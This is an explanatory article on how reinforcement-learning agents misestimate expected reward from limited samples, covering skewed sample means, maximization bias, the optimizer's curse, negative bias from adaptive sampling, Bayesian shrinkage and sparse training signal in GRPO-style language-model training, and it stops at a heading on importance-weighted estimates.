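# How learned agents misestimate expected reward from limited samples

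## Estimating expected reward from a sample

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. A reward is a number that scores what just happened, such as the points from a move in a game, or a 1 for a correct answer to a maths question or a click on an advertisement. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so it must estimate how much each course of action would bring in on average. Its estimate will nearly always be somewhat off, because it has a limited number of tries and the reward from each depends partly on luck.

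Errors of this sort do harm mainly when they don't cancel out, and they often don't because of how agents collect samples, choose among the results and reuse old data. The estimates are then predictably too high in some circumstances and too low in others. Researchers have studied the problem with proofs, simulated agents and, more recently, language models, which developers now also train with rewards.

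### Policy, return and value

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, each with a random reward drawn from its own fixed distribution. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) traces the name to the slot machine, called a "bandit" because it takes the player's money.

Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. The steady machine pays 0.5 on every pull. The jackpot machine pays 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, by which the agent picks its actions, such as "always pull the jackpot machine" or "toss a coin to decide which machine to pull". The return is the total reward collected in one run. Here a run is a single pull, so the return is what that pull pays. In other tasks a run may be a whole game, and many formulations then multiply each later reward by a discount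 factor so that it counts for less.

The value of a policy is its expected return, the average return over infinitely many runs. Always pulling the jackpot machine has a value of 0.01 × 100 = 1. Always pulling the steady machine has a value of 0.5, and the coin-tossing policy is halfway between, at 0.75. The value of an action is the expected return from taking it and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew these values could solve the bandit by always pulling the jackpot machine.

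### Right on average

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate of a value. The obvious one is the sample mean, or Monte Carlo estimate: add up the payouts and divide by the number of pulls. An estimator's bias is the average of estimate minus true value over repeated samples, so a positive bias means overestimation. For the sample mean the bias is zero, and the proof takes one line. Say the agent settles beforehand on $n$ pulls of the jackpot machine, with independent payouts $X_1, \dots, X_n$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

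$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_1 + \dots + X_n}{n}\right] = \frac{1 + \dots + 1}{n} = 1.$$

This holds for any $n$, even a single pull, and however unevenly the machine pays.

The agent does have to settle on $n$ beforehand, though. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, work out the case of an agent that pulls until its first success and then stops. If a pull succeeds with probability $\mu$ and the agent needs $N$ pulls, its estimated success rate is $1/N$, and the average of that over many agents is

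$$\frac{\mu \ln(1/\mu)}{1-\mu},$$

which exceeds $\mu$ for every $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0.01$ the formula gives about 0.047. Agents that play the jackpot machine this way therefore put its value at 4.65 on average, when it is really 1. An agent that wins on its first pull arrives at an estimate of 100, an agent that needs 200 pulls arrives at 0.5, and the average over agents counts both equally. Pool the pulls of a great many such agents, and total payout divided by total pulls comes back to 1.

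### Wrong most of the time

Zero bias means that estimates are correct on average across many agents, each with its own sample, but any one agent has only one sample. Suppose an agent follows the rules and makes exactly 20 pulls of the jackpot machine. The chance that it sees no payout is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%, and in that case it estimates the machine's value at 0.

| Payouts in 20 pulls | Estimated value | Share of agents |
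|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 1.6% |
| 3 or more | 15 or more | 0.1% |

The agents' estimates average exactly 1, the machine's true expected reward, but no agent's estimate is 1, because 20 pulls can only produce estimates of 0, 5, 10 and so on. About four in five agents estimate 0, and the rest overestimate the reward at least fivefold. Because the estimator's distribution is skewed in this way, an unbiased estimate can be too low most of the time.

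The severity of the skew depends on how many payouts the agent can expect to see. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give a milder case in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, a psychological study of how people learn odds by trying. In their example, 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a source in which the critical event has probability 0.1. Each person can expect to see the event twice, but only 285 will see it exactly twice, while 323 will see it more often and 392 will see it once or never. The jackpot machine pays out a tenth as often as this event occurs, so over 20 pulls an agent can expect only a fifth of a payout. With 100 pulls, 37% of estimates are too low, 37% are exactly right and 26% are too high. With 1,000 pulls, the errors are almost evenly split, with about 46% of estimates too low and 42% too high.

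Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. A single pull of the jackpot machine has a variance of 99, and averaging $n$ pulls divides that by $n$. After 20 pulls the variance is 4.95, which corresponds to a typical error (the square root) of about 2.2, more than twice the value that the agent is trying to learn. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the mean squared error, a common measure of overall accuracy. An agent that ignored its data and always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 1, all of it from bias, and would do better than the unbiased sample mean until the sample reached 99 pulls. So lack of bias alone is not a strong reason to prefer an estimator, at least for small samples of rare rewards.

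Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021), in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, trace the error to how a sample mean weights outcomes. It weights each outcome by how often it occurred in the data, when the right weight is how often it occurs in the long run. They call this discrepancy sampling error. After 20 pulls with no payout, the agent estimates an expected reward of 0, which would be correct for a machine that never pays. The policy's randomness adds to the error. An agent that chooses between two machines by tossing a coin may happen to pull one of them 60% of the time, which gives that machine too much weight in the average. The agent can correct this part of the error because it knows that its policy assigns each machine 50%, but it can't correct for the jackpot in the same way because it doesn't know the jackpot's probability.

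Skewed errors matter most when an agent has to choose. After 20 pulls of each machine, it will prefer the steady one 82% of the time, although the steady one is worth half as much. *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill) calls a method "unfair" if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better, and shows that comparing sample means can be unfair in this way. In the paper's example, one policy earns a sure reward of $r$ and the other earns 1 with probability $p$, where $r < p < 0.5$. After one run of each, the agent picks the better policy only with probability $p$. Even with more runs, the comparison is still unfair if $r$ and $p$ are small enough.

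Arguably, the agent is being sensible. A gambler with 20 pulls left is likely to earn more from the steady machine, which pays 10 in total, because the jackpot machine has an 82% chance of paying nothing over those pulls. Doroudi and colleagues consider ranking policies by which one would more often earn more over a given number of runs. Under that ranking, the sample mean is fair by definition. However, A may usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, so there may be no best policy. Ranking by expected return avoids this problem. The two rankings agree whenever the returns have symmetric distributions, such as the normal distribution, so any disagreement comes from skew.

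Estimation error is different from reward misspecification, in which an agent is rewarded for the wrong thing. An agent that earns reward for clicks on advertisements, when its owner wanted sales, has a misspecified reward and can still do the wrong thing even if it estimates its click rate precisely. The agent that rates the jackpot machine at 0 has the intended reward but a wrong estimate of the machine's average payout, which more pulls would correct.

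### What gives the errors a direction

Skew tends to make individual estimates too low or too high, but it doesn't change their average. Three common steps can shift that average or make the skew much worse.

An agent often takes the largest of its estimates as the value of the best option. This overestimates the value on average, because an option with lucky draws is more likely to have the largest estimate (maximization bias). Agents also use past results to decide which options to sample next. An option with an unlucky start then gets few further tries and keeps its low average, while one with a lucky start gets more tries, which bring its average back down. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) uses this asymmetry to prove underestimation. Because the two biases have opposite signs, an agent subject to both can overestimate or underestimate overall, as Shin and colleagues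 point out.

Often the data come from one policy, the behaviour policy, but the analyst wants to estimate the expected reward of another, the target policy. The analyst can still get an unbiased estimate by multiplying each return by an importance weight, which is large for runs that are much more likely under the target policy than under the behaviour policy. The weighted returns can be severely skewed, because a few rare runs with huge weights may make up most of the total.

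### Where the estimate goes

In many agents the estimate is a stored value, a number in a table or the output of a neural network, which the agent consults whenever it chooses. For a bandit the agent can keep a running average. After the $n$-th pull of a machine, with payout $R$, it replaces its old estimate $Q$ by

$$Q + \frac{1}{n}(R - Q).$$

After 20 blank pulls of the jackpot machine, $Q$ is 0. If the 21st pull wins, $Q$ jumps to about 4.8, and it takes another 79 blank pulls to bring it down to the true value of 1. An error in $Q$ remains if the agent stops pulling before new data correct it. In tasks with many steps, an agent may cut a run short and add its stored estimate for the situation it has reached to the rewards collected so far. This is called bootstrapping, and it passes errors in the estimated values of later situations to those of earlier ones.

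Other agents use the estimate as a training signal and then discard it. Policy gradient methods keep the policy itself as a network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and estimate from each batch of runs which adjustment would raise the policy's value $v$. Hanna and colleagues write the quantity to estimate as

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial \theta} \propto \mathbb{E}\left[q(S,A)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\log \pi_\theta(A \mid S)\right].$$

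For each action $A$ in situation $S$, the formula multiplies the parameter change that would make the action more likely under the policy $\pi_\theta$ by an estimate $q$ of the reward that follows, then averages these products. The expectation is again an average over unlimited data, and a batch gives only a sample mean, so sampling error here distorts the direction and size of a training step.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models with rewards. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and a checking program gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if not. The group's average is the estimate of the policy's expected reward on that question. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than that expected reward. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the plain form of the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus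 the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group fails, the average and all the advantages are 0, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

That is the jackpot machine again. For a model that answers a question correctly with probability $p$, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both successes and failures as

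$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G,$$

which is roughly $Gp$ when $p$ is small. At $p = 0.01$ and eight answers it is about 8%, so some 92% of groups produce no signal. The odds improve quickly on easier questions: *ThinkPrior* (2026) puts the chance for groups of eight at 33.7% when $p$ is 0.05 and at 99.2% when $p$ is one half. With the plain form of the advantage, the occasional group with a success would make up for the silent groups over a long enough series, just as the estimates of 5 and 10 make up for all the zeros in the table above. A training run with a limited budget may not go on for that long.

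A language model can also judge what to do next without any change to its parameters, if its prompt (the text it receives) lists past actions and their rewards. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments of this kind with bandit problems and simple games. One of them traced the models' poor exploration to frequency bias, a tendency to repeat the action that occurs most often in the prompt, and to greediness, an early commitment to the action with the best rewards so far. The models also failed to act on knowledge they already had.

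A model does not weigh the examples in its prompt by a fixed formula, so its estimate of expected reward can contain two errors. The sample may be misleading, as when twenty pulls of the jackpot machine all pay nothing, and the model's estimate may also differ from what the sample supports. An experimenter can separate the two by computing the sample mean from the same prompt, then comparing it with the true value to measure the first error and with the model's answer to measure the second.

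## Proofs about picking and sampling the options that look best

Once an agent has estimated the value of each option, it often needs to know what the best one is worth. A gambler needs that number to decide whether to play at all, and an agent that bootstraps needs it to estimate the reward from the part of a run it hasn't seen. The largest estimate is on average higher than the best option's true value, even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

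### The largest of several estimates

Write $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ for the true values of $K$ options and $\hat\mu_1, \dots, \hat\mu_K$ for unbiased estimates of them. In every possible sample, the largest estimate is at least as large as the estimate of option $j$, whichever option $j$ is. The same must then hold for the averages over samples:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat\mu_i\right] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_j] = \mu_j.$$

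Since $j$ can be any option, it can be the best one, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i \hat\mu_i\right] \ge \max_i \mu_i.$$

The gap between the two sides is the maximization bias. It is zero only if the best option always has the largest estimate, so the inequality is strict if there is any chance that a worse option is estimated higher than the best one. The proof holds whatever the shape of the reward distributions, and the estimates needn't be independent or use equal amounts of data.

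For a sense of size, take eight actions whose rewards all follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Every action loses on average, so an agent that is free to walk away with 0 should do so. After $n$ draws of each action, each estimate is normal around −0.1 with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The largest of eight independent standard normal draws averages about 1.42, so the best-looking action appears to be worth, on average,

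$$-0.1 + \frac{1.42}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Draws of each action | Average of the largest estimate | Share of agents with some estimate above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 75% |
| 200 | 0.00 | 48% |
| 400 | −0.03 | 17% |
| 1,000 | −0.05 | under 1% |

The average stays above zero until $n$ is about 200, or about 1,600 draws in all. Until then, a typical agent believes it has found a winning action when none exists. Halving the bias takes four times as many draws.

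The bias grows with the number of options, though not fast. For options of equal value with standard normal errors, Shin and colleagues note that it rises in proportion to $\sqrt{2 \log K}$ when $K$ is large. The exact figures are 0.56 for two options, 1.42 for eight and 2.51 for a hundred. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, quote a ceiling that doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions:

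$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_i)}.$$

For the eight actions this comes to $2.65/\sqrt{n}$, nearly twice the real bias, so it is better as a guarantee than as a forecast.

The gaps between the true values matter at least as much. If one option is far better than the rest, luck rarely changes which estimate is largest, and the bias from picking the maximum almost disappears. This bias also disappears if all the estimates share the same error. If an agent's reward counter reads 3 too high for every option, the agent still ranks the options correctly, and its largest estimate is 3 too high because of the counter, not because the agent picked the maximum.

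### The optimizer's curse

Someone who acts on the largest estimate cares about a slightly different gap, between what the chosen option promised and what it turns out to deliver. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this gap in decision analysis, where analysts estimate the value of each alternative and recommend the one that ranks highest. They call the average gap the expected disappointment. It is at least as large as the maximization bias, because the chosen option may not be the best one:

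$$\mathbb{E}[\text{estimate of the chosen option}] \ge \max_i \mu_i \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{true value of the chosen option}].$$

An online explainer, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest illustration. Three alternatives each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from choosing that alternative is also 0.85.

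When the options differ in true value, the expected disappointment has two parts. If there are two options, each estimated with a standard deviation of 1, and one is truly better by 1, the expected disappointment is 0.44. Maximization bias accounts for 0.20, and the other 0.24 is the loss from choosing the worse option, which happens 24% of the time. If the better option leads by 3, the total falls to 0.06. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the disappointment figures in one of their charts because of a simulation error, but the corrected figures still show disappointment shrinking as the true values move apart.

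Even when an analyst's estimates are all careful and unbiased, a client who always takes the top recommendation will find that results fall short of the forecasts on average.

### How the error spreads through value updates

In a bandit the agent may never use its inflated maximum for anything. In a task with many steps it often builds the maximum into its other estimates. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each situation $s$. After the agent takes the action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in situation $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

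$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The second term is the largest of several noisy estimates, so the target is too high on average. Once $Q(s,a)$ has absorbed the excess, it becomes a candidate for the maximum when the agent updates whatever situation came before $s$.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. They had in mind agents that replace the table of estimates by a neural network or something similar, which never fits every value exactly. They model the misfit as independent noise, spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $K$ actions in the next situation are equally good, the maximum is too high on average by

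$$c = \varepsilon\,\frac{K-1}{K+1},$$

and the target is too high by $\gamma c$. If the actions differ, the excess lies somewhere between 0 and $\gamma c$. Thrun and Schwartz expect it to be near the top of that range in navigation, where several movements often lead to places of about equal merit, and near the bottom in board games, where good moves are few.

Their bound comes from a task in which the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal. Values should rise as the agent gets closer. The last step before the goal is worth 1, the step before that $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on. Now add the overestimation. The agent values the second-to-last step at $\gamma(1 + c)$, and if that exceeds 1, being two steps from the goal looks better than being one step away. The agent is therefore likely to fail to learn the best policy whenever

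$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With five actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on $\gamma$ is about 0.94.

Lowering the discount factor to avoid this causes trouble on long routes. Far from the goal, the values of neighbouring steps, $\gamma^{L}$ and $\gamma^{L-1}$, are nearly equal, so a small overestimate can put them in the wrong order. For a route of 60 steps and five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculate that no discount factor works unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward at the goal. This is a worst case, because it assumes that all five actions are equally good and that the errors are independent. Still, in their simulated robot task, the best of several learning methods failed completely once $\gamma$ reached 0.98. One of the weaker methods often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no run could earn more than 1.

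Agents that store every value exactly in a table can also overestimate, because random rewards make their estimates noisy. In *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning*, Lee, Hu and He (2021) prove that if Q-learning's initial estimates are right on average, its later estimates are never below the true values on average. They compare Q-learning with an imaginary agent that gets the same random rewards but always looks up its estimate for the truly best next action, where Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. The imaginary agent's estimates stay right on average, and Q-learning's can never be lower, since a maximum is never less than any one entry. The proof applies the inequality for a single maximum repeatedly. The result doesn't cover an agent that starts with every estimate at 0 in a task full of positive rewards, because its initial estimates are too low.

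The excess is worst when situations lead back to themselves. If each maximum is persistently too high by $c$, each update adds $\gamma c$, which carries into the next maximum, and the total settles at $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.95$ that is 19 times $c$. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tested this discount factor on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets that nearly all lose 5.3 cents on average and an option to stop playing for \$0. Every bet leads back to the same table. After 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, ordinary Q-learning valued each bet at between \$22.63 and \$22.67. With a step size that shrank more slowly, so that early errors faded sooner, it still valued them at about \$9.60. Q-learning with a table is known to reach the correct values given endless experience, but 100,000 rounds were evidently far too few.

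### Choosing with one half of the data and scoring with the other

The maximum is too high because the same lucky draws that get an option chosen also raise its reported average. Van Hasselt's double estimator avoids this by splitting the sample at random into halves A and B, finding the option with the largest average in A, and reporting that option's average in B. The draws in B don't affect the choice, so the average in B is an unbiased estimate of the chosen option's expected reward, whichever option that is.

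It is unbiased for the chosen option, though, and the chosen option may not be the best. If $a^*$ is the winner in A, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat\mu^B_{a^*}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{a^*}] \le \max_i \mu_i,$$

with strict inequality whenever half A has any chance of picking a worse option. As an estimate of the best option's value, the double estimator therefore errs downwards. It is exactly right for the eight losing actions, since they are all worth −0.1 and no choice among them can be a mistake.

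The double estimator's average error can be slightly larger than that of the larger sample mean. Suppose an agent pulls the steady machine (worth 0.5) and the jackpot machine (worth 1) 20 times each. If it takes the larger sample mean, its estimate of the best machine's value averages 1.41. The double estimator has ten pulls of each machine in half A, and 90% of the time these include no jackpot, so it picks the steady machine and estimates 0.5. Its estimate averages 0.55. The true value is 1, so the larger sample mean is too high by 0.41 on average, and the double estimator is too low by 0.45.

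Splitting also makes the estimates less accurate, since each half has only half the data. Waltz and Okhrin describe the usual remedy, which is to swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two answers. This lowers the variance but does not change the bias. They also cite older statistical work showing that for various reward distributions, no unbiased estimator of the best option's value exists. One compromise is to weight each option's average by the probability that it is the largest. The bias of this estimator always lies between that of the double estimator and that of the plain maximum.

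Waltz and Okhrin's own proposal averages the estimates of all the options that a statistical test can't distinguish from the leader. At the test's one extreme of strictness, only the leader remains, so the result is the plain maximum. A laxer setting includes more runners-up in the average and lowers the estimate. An agent facing the eight losing actions would usually average most of them and get an estimate close to −0.1. But an agent with one excellent option and several decent ones might average those too, and underrate the excellent one.

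The least biased estimate may not make the best agent. Waltz and Okhrin cite earlier experiments in which overestimation or underestimation was sometimes harmless, depending on the noise, the number of actions and how much they differed. One possible reason is that overrating an action leads an agent to try it, which is sometimes the right choice. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two tables and uses each to score the other's choices. It did better than ordinary Q-learning at roulette, and versions of it later did well in video games.

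### Lucky streaks get corrected and unlucky ones don't

The results so far assume a fixed number of draws for each option. Most agents instead choose what to sample as they go, and draw more from the options that look good. This is called adaptive sampling, and it biases estimates downward rather than upward.

Suppose many agents each pull both slot machines once, then always pull the machine with the higher average. After the first round, 1% of agents estimate the jackpot machine at 100 and 99% estimate it at 0, so the estimates average exactly 1, the true value. The 99% never pull the jackpot machine again, and their estimate stays at 0. The other 1% keep pulling it, and after a thousand pulls most of their estimates have fallen to near 1. The average over all the agents has then fallen from 1 to about 0.01. It falls even though the later pulls are fair, because only the agents whose estimates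 were too high make them.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, prove that this is general. Their theorem needs two conditions on how the agent picks its next option:

- Exploit: if the agent would pick an option at its present average, it would also pick it at a higher average, given the same number of draws and the same results elsewhere.
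- Independence of irrelevant options: when the agent doesn't pick an option, that option's results have no influence on which of the others it picks.

Under these conditions, after any number of rounds fixed in advance, each option's sample mean is on average at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the number of draws an option receives doesn't depend on its own results. With two options, the Exploit condition alone is enough.

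The conditions are easy to meet. Nie and colleagues show that they hold for the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the highest average, and for the variant that takes a random option some small fraction of the time. They also hold for upper-confidence-bound methods, which add a bonus to each option's average that shrinks as it is drawn more, so that options that have rarely been tried are tried again, and for common forms of Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best. The theorem applies to good options as well as bad ones, so an analyst with data from a clinical trial that assigned more patients to promising treatments should expect the average result of every treatment, including the best, to be somewhat too low.

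The size of the error depends on how much a single bad draw changes the agent's later sampling. A bad draw makes no difference to an option so far behind that the agent would have ignored it anyway. If the agent keeps sampling the option regardless, later draws soon correct the estimate. Nie and colleagues find the largest biases between these cases, where a rival is close enough to take over but not so close that the agent keeps returning to both. In their simulations, the greedy rule left even the best option with a lasting negative bias, because in some runs the agent abandoned it for good after a poor start. With an upper-confidence-bound method, the best option's bias soon went to zero, while the biases of weaker options could persist. Psychologists call the same asymmetry the hot stove effect when people avoid whatever once went badly.

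### The covariance formula

Shin and colleagues give an exact expression for the bias of one option's average, whatever rule the agent uses to sample or to stop. It takes only a few lines to derive. Let $N$ be the number of draws the option ends up with, $S$ the total reward from them, and $\hat\mu = S/N$ the sample mean. Each draw has expected reward $\mu$ at the moment the agent decides to make it, whatever led to the decision, so the total satisfies

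$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[N].$$

This is a version of a result called Wald's identity, and it needs $\mathbb{E}[N]$ to be finite. Since $S = \hat\mu N$, the covariance of the sample mean with the number of draws is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu N] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu]\,\mathbb{E}[N] = (\mu - \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu])\,\mathbb{E}[N],$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

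When high averages tend to come with many draws, as they do when an agent chases success, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Both signs reverse when high averages tend to come with few draws. The agent that pulls the jackpot machine until its first win had estimates that averaged 4.65 instead of 1 because an early win means both a high average and a short run.

Pooling all the agents' pulls removes the bias because it weights each agent's sample mean by its number of pulls, which eliminates the covariance in the formula.

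### Two coins and three tosses

Both errors can occur in the same three draws. Nie and colleagues analyse an agent with two coins, each paying 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent tosses each coin once, then gives the third toss to the coin with the higher result, or to coin 1 if they tie. For coins with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ the biases are

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2(1-\mu_2)(1-\mu_1).$$

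With fair coins, both equal −0.0625. The first two tosses can fall in four ways, each with probability one quarter, and the table averages over the third toss.

| First tosses (coin 1, coin 2) | Third toss goes to | Coin 1's mean | Coin 2's mean | Larger of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | coin 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | coin 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | coin 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
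| 0, 0 | coin 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Each coin has a true value of 0.5 but an average estimate of 0.4375, as the theorem implies. An agent that reports the higher estimate will still report 0.6875 on average, which is 0.1875 too high. The covariance formula confirms the underestimate for coin 1. That coin is tossed 1.75 times on average, and the covariance between its sample mean and its number of tosses is 0.109. Dividing this covariance by 1.75 gives 0.0625, the difference between 0.5 and 0.4375.

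Whether the estimates are too high or too low depends on which estimate we mean. An analyst who decided beforehand to study coin 2 will tend to underrate it, while one who waits to see which coin did better will tend to overrate the winner, even from the same data.

### Rules for the sign

Shin and colleagues generalize this by considering what would happen if one of an option's rewards had been higher and every other possible reward had stayed the same. Sampling is optimistic if the option would then have received at least as many draws. Stopping is optimistic if the experiment would have ended sooner. Choosing is optimistic if the analyst would have been more likely to report on that option. They prove that optimistic sampling alone makes the sample mean too low on average, and that optimistic stopping alone or optimistic choosing alone makes it too high.

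One example from Shin and colleagues isolates the effect of stopping. An experimenter draws alternately from two options and stops once the first is far enough ahead of the second, or after 200 draws at most. The stopping rule is optimistic for the first option, meaning that high results bring the end closer, so that option's average comes out too high. The second option's average comes out too low because its low results bring the end closer. Shin and colleagues ran this 10,000 times with equal options and 10,000 times with a true gap. Both biases appeared in both cases, but they were smaller for the equal options, whose runs lasted longer.

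When an agent samples, stops and chooses adaptively all at once, the three separate rules are no longer enough to determine the direction of the bias, but a combined test sometimes is. The test uses a quantity that equals 1 divided by an option's number of draws if that option is chosen, and 0 otherwise. If raising one of the option's rewards can only increase this quantity, the reported mean is too high on average. Shin and colleagues apply this test to lil'UCB, an upper-confidence-bound method for finding the best option. It stops when one option's draws reach a fixed multiple of all the other options' draws combined, and reports that option. When the winner's rewards are higher, it takes the lead earlier, so the other options get fewer draws and the winner needs fewer draws to reach the multiple. The mean that lil'UCB reports for its winner is therefore always biased upwards.

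Nie and colleagues also used lil'UCB, and found that all its averages were too low. The two results don't contradict each other, because Nie and colleagues stopped the algorithm after a fixed number of rounds and looked at every option, while Shin and colleagues let it stop by its own rule and looked only at the winner. Shin and colleagues nonetheless call the earlier paper "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". They worry that someone will read its title, take a winning option's average as a cautious estimate, and put that option into use expecting at least that much reward.

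As a criticism of the title, the complaint is fair. "Adaptively collected data have negative bias" sounds like a statement about any number computed from such data, and the number people most often want is the estimate for the winner. The theorem is sound, though, and Nie and colleagues do mention the winner's curse in their related work section, as a separate problem that comes from selective reporting.

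More data remove all these biases only if they come from the option being estimated. A companion paper by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, shows that a growing average number of draws isn't enough. In its counterexample, an agent draws once from an option with standard normal rewards. If the result is extreme in either direction, the agent switches to another option for good, and otherwise it stays. If results more than 1.96 from zero count as extreme, 5% of agents switch after a single draw, and their estimates of the first option's average reward remain wrong by at least 1.96. Yet the average number of draws from that option across all agents grows without limit as the experiment continues. The reported estimate is guaranteed to converge if the number of draws behind it grows without limit in practically every run.

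### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse by using background knowledge to adjust estimates. An analyst who has seen many projects knows roughly what similar ones tend to be worth, and can treat a very high estimate as probably part merit and part luck. In Bayesian statistics, this background knowledge is expressed as a prior, a probability distribution over the true value before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, whose mean replaces the raw estimate.

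With a normal prior centred on $\mu_0$ with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and $N$ draws with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean is

$$\frac{\mu_0/\sigma_0^2 + N\hat\mu/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}.$$

This is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the sample mean. The sample mean gets more weight when there are more draws and less when the draws are noisier, so the estimates for poorly measured options move furthest towards the prior's centre.

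Estimating each option's value by its posterior mean removes the curse if the prior is right. An option's true value then equals its posterior mean on average, given everything the agent has seen. Because the agent chooses using only what it has seen, this also holds for the chosen option, so the agent is not disappointed on average. The same reasoning covers adaptive sampling and stopping, as long as those decisions also depend only on the data.

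Suppose eight options have true values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent gets one draw of each, with noise variance 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.01. The posterior mean is half the raw estimate, so the agent expects 1.01 on average from the option it chooses, which matches that option's average true value.

This works only if the prior is about right. If the agent assumes the true values have a standard deviation of 2 when the actual figure is 1, it shrinks its estimates too little and expects 1.61, which is 0.60 too high. If it assumes 0.5, it expects 0.40, which is too low by the same amount. A prior with the right spread but centred on 1 instead of 0 gives 1.51. The formula also requires the noise variance, which the agent usually has to estimate from the same few draws.

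When every option has the same prior and equally noisy data, shrinkage changes the agent's estimates but not its choice, because all the estimates move toward the prior mean by the same proportion. Shrinkage can change the choice when some options have more data than others. With the same prior and noise as before, an option that scored 2.0 on a single draw has its estimate shrunk to 1.0, while one that averaged 1.5 over nine draws has its estimate shrunk only to 1.35, so the agent picks the second option.

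*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a co-author of a paper similar to Smith and Winkler's that appeared a year later, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method estimates the prior's centre and spread from the options themselves. If the estimates differ no more than noise would explain, the options are probably much alike, and all the estimates should move most of the way to their common average. This would work well for an agent facing the eight losing actions. The method requires a fair number of comparable options, because with only two or three it is very hard to tell real differences from noise.

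Even with a correct prior, shrunken estimates are right only on average over the whole population of options, and the estimate for any particular option is biased. In the example with eight options, one that is truly worth 2 will look worth 1 on average after a single draw, and the agent may well pass over it. The same shrinkage keeps the agent from overvaluing the many mediocre options that scored 2 by luck.

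The prior matters most when rewards are rare. After 20 blank pulls of the jackpot machine, the sample mean is 0. An agent that initially considered every win probability from 0 to 1 equally likely now estimates the chance of a win at 1 in 22 and values the machine at about 4.5. An agent whose prior is equivalent to having seen one win in 100 earlier pulls estimates the chance at 1 in 120 and the value at 0.83. This is still above the steady machine's 0.5, so the agent correctly prefers the jackpot machine. Both agents saw the same 20 pulls, so their estimates differ because of their priors.

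## Proofs and constructed examples about importance-weighted estimates

So far the agent could always pull the machine it wanted to know about, but often that isn't possible. A hospital considering a new treatment rule, for example, has records only from the old one and wants to estimate how well the new rule would work before using it on patients. This is called off-policy evaluation, and its basic tool is importance sampling. The estimates are right on average for any amount of data, but their distribution can be so skewed that in a typical sample a policy worth almost 40 ranks below one worth 1.4.

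### Reweighting old runs

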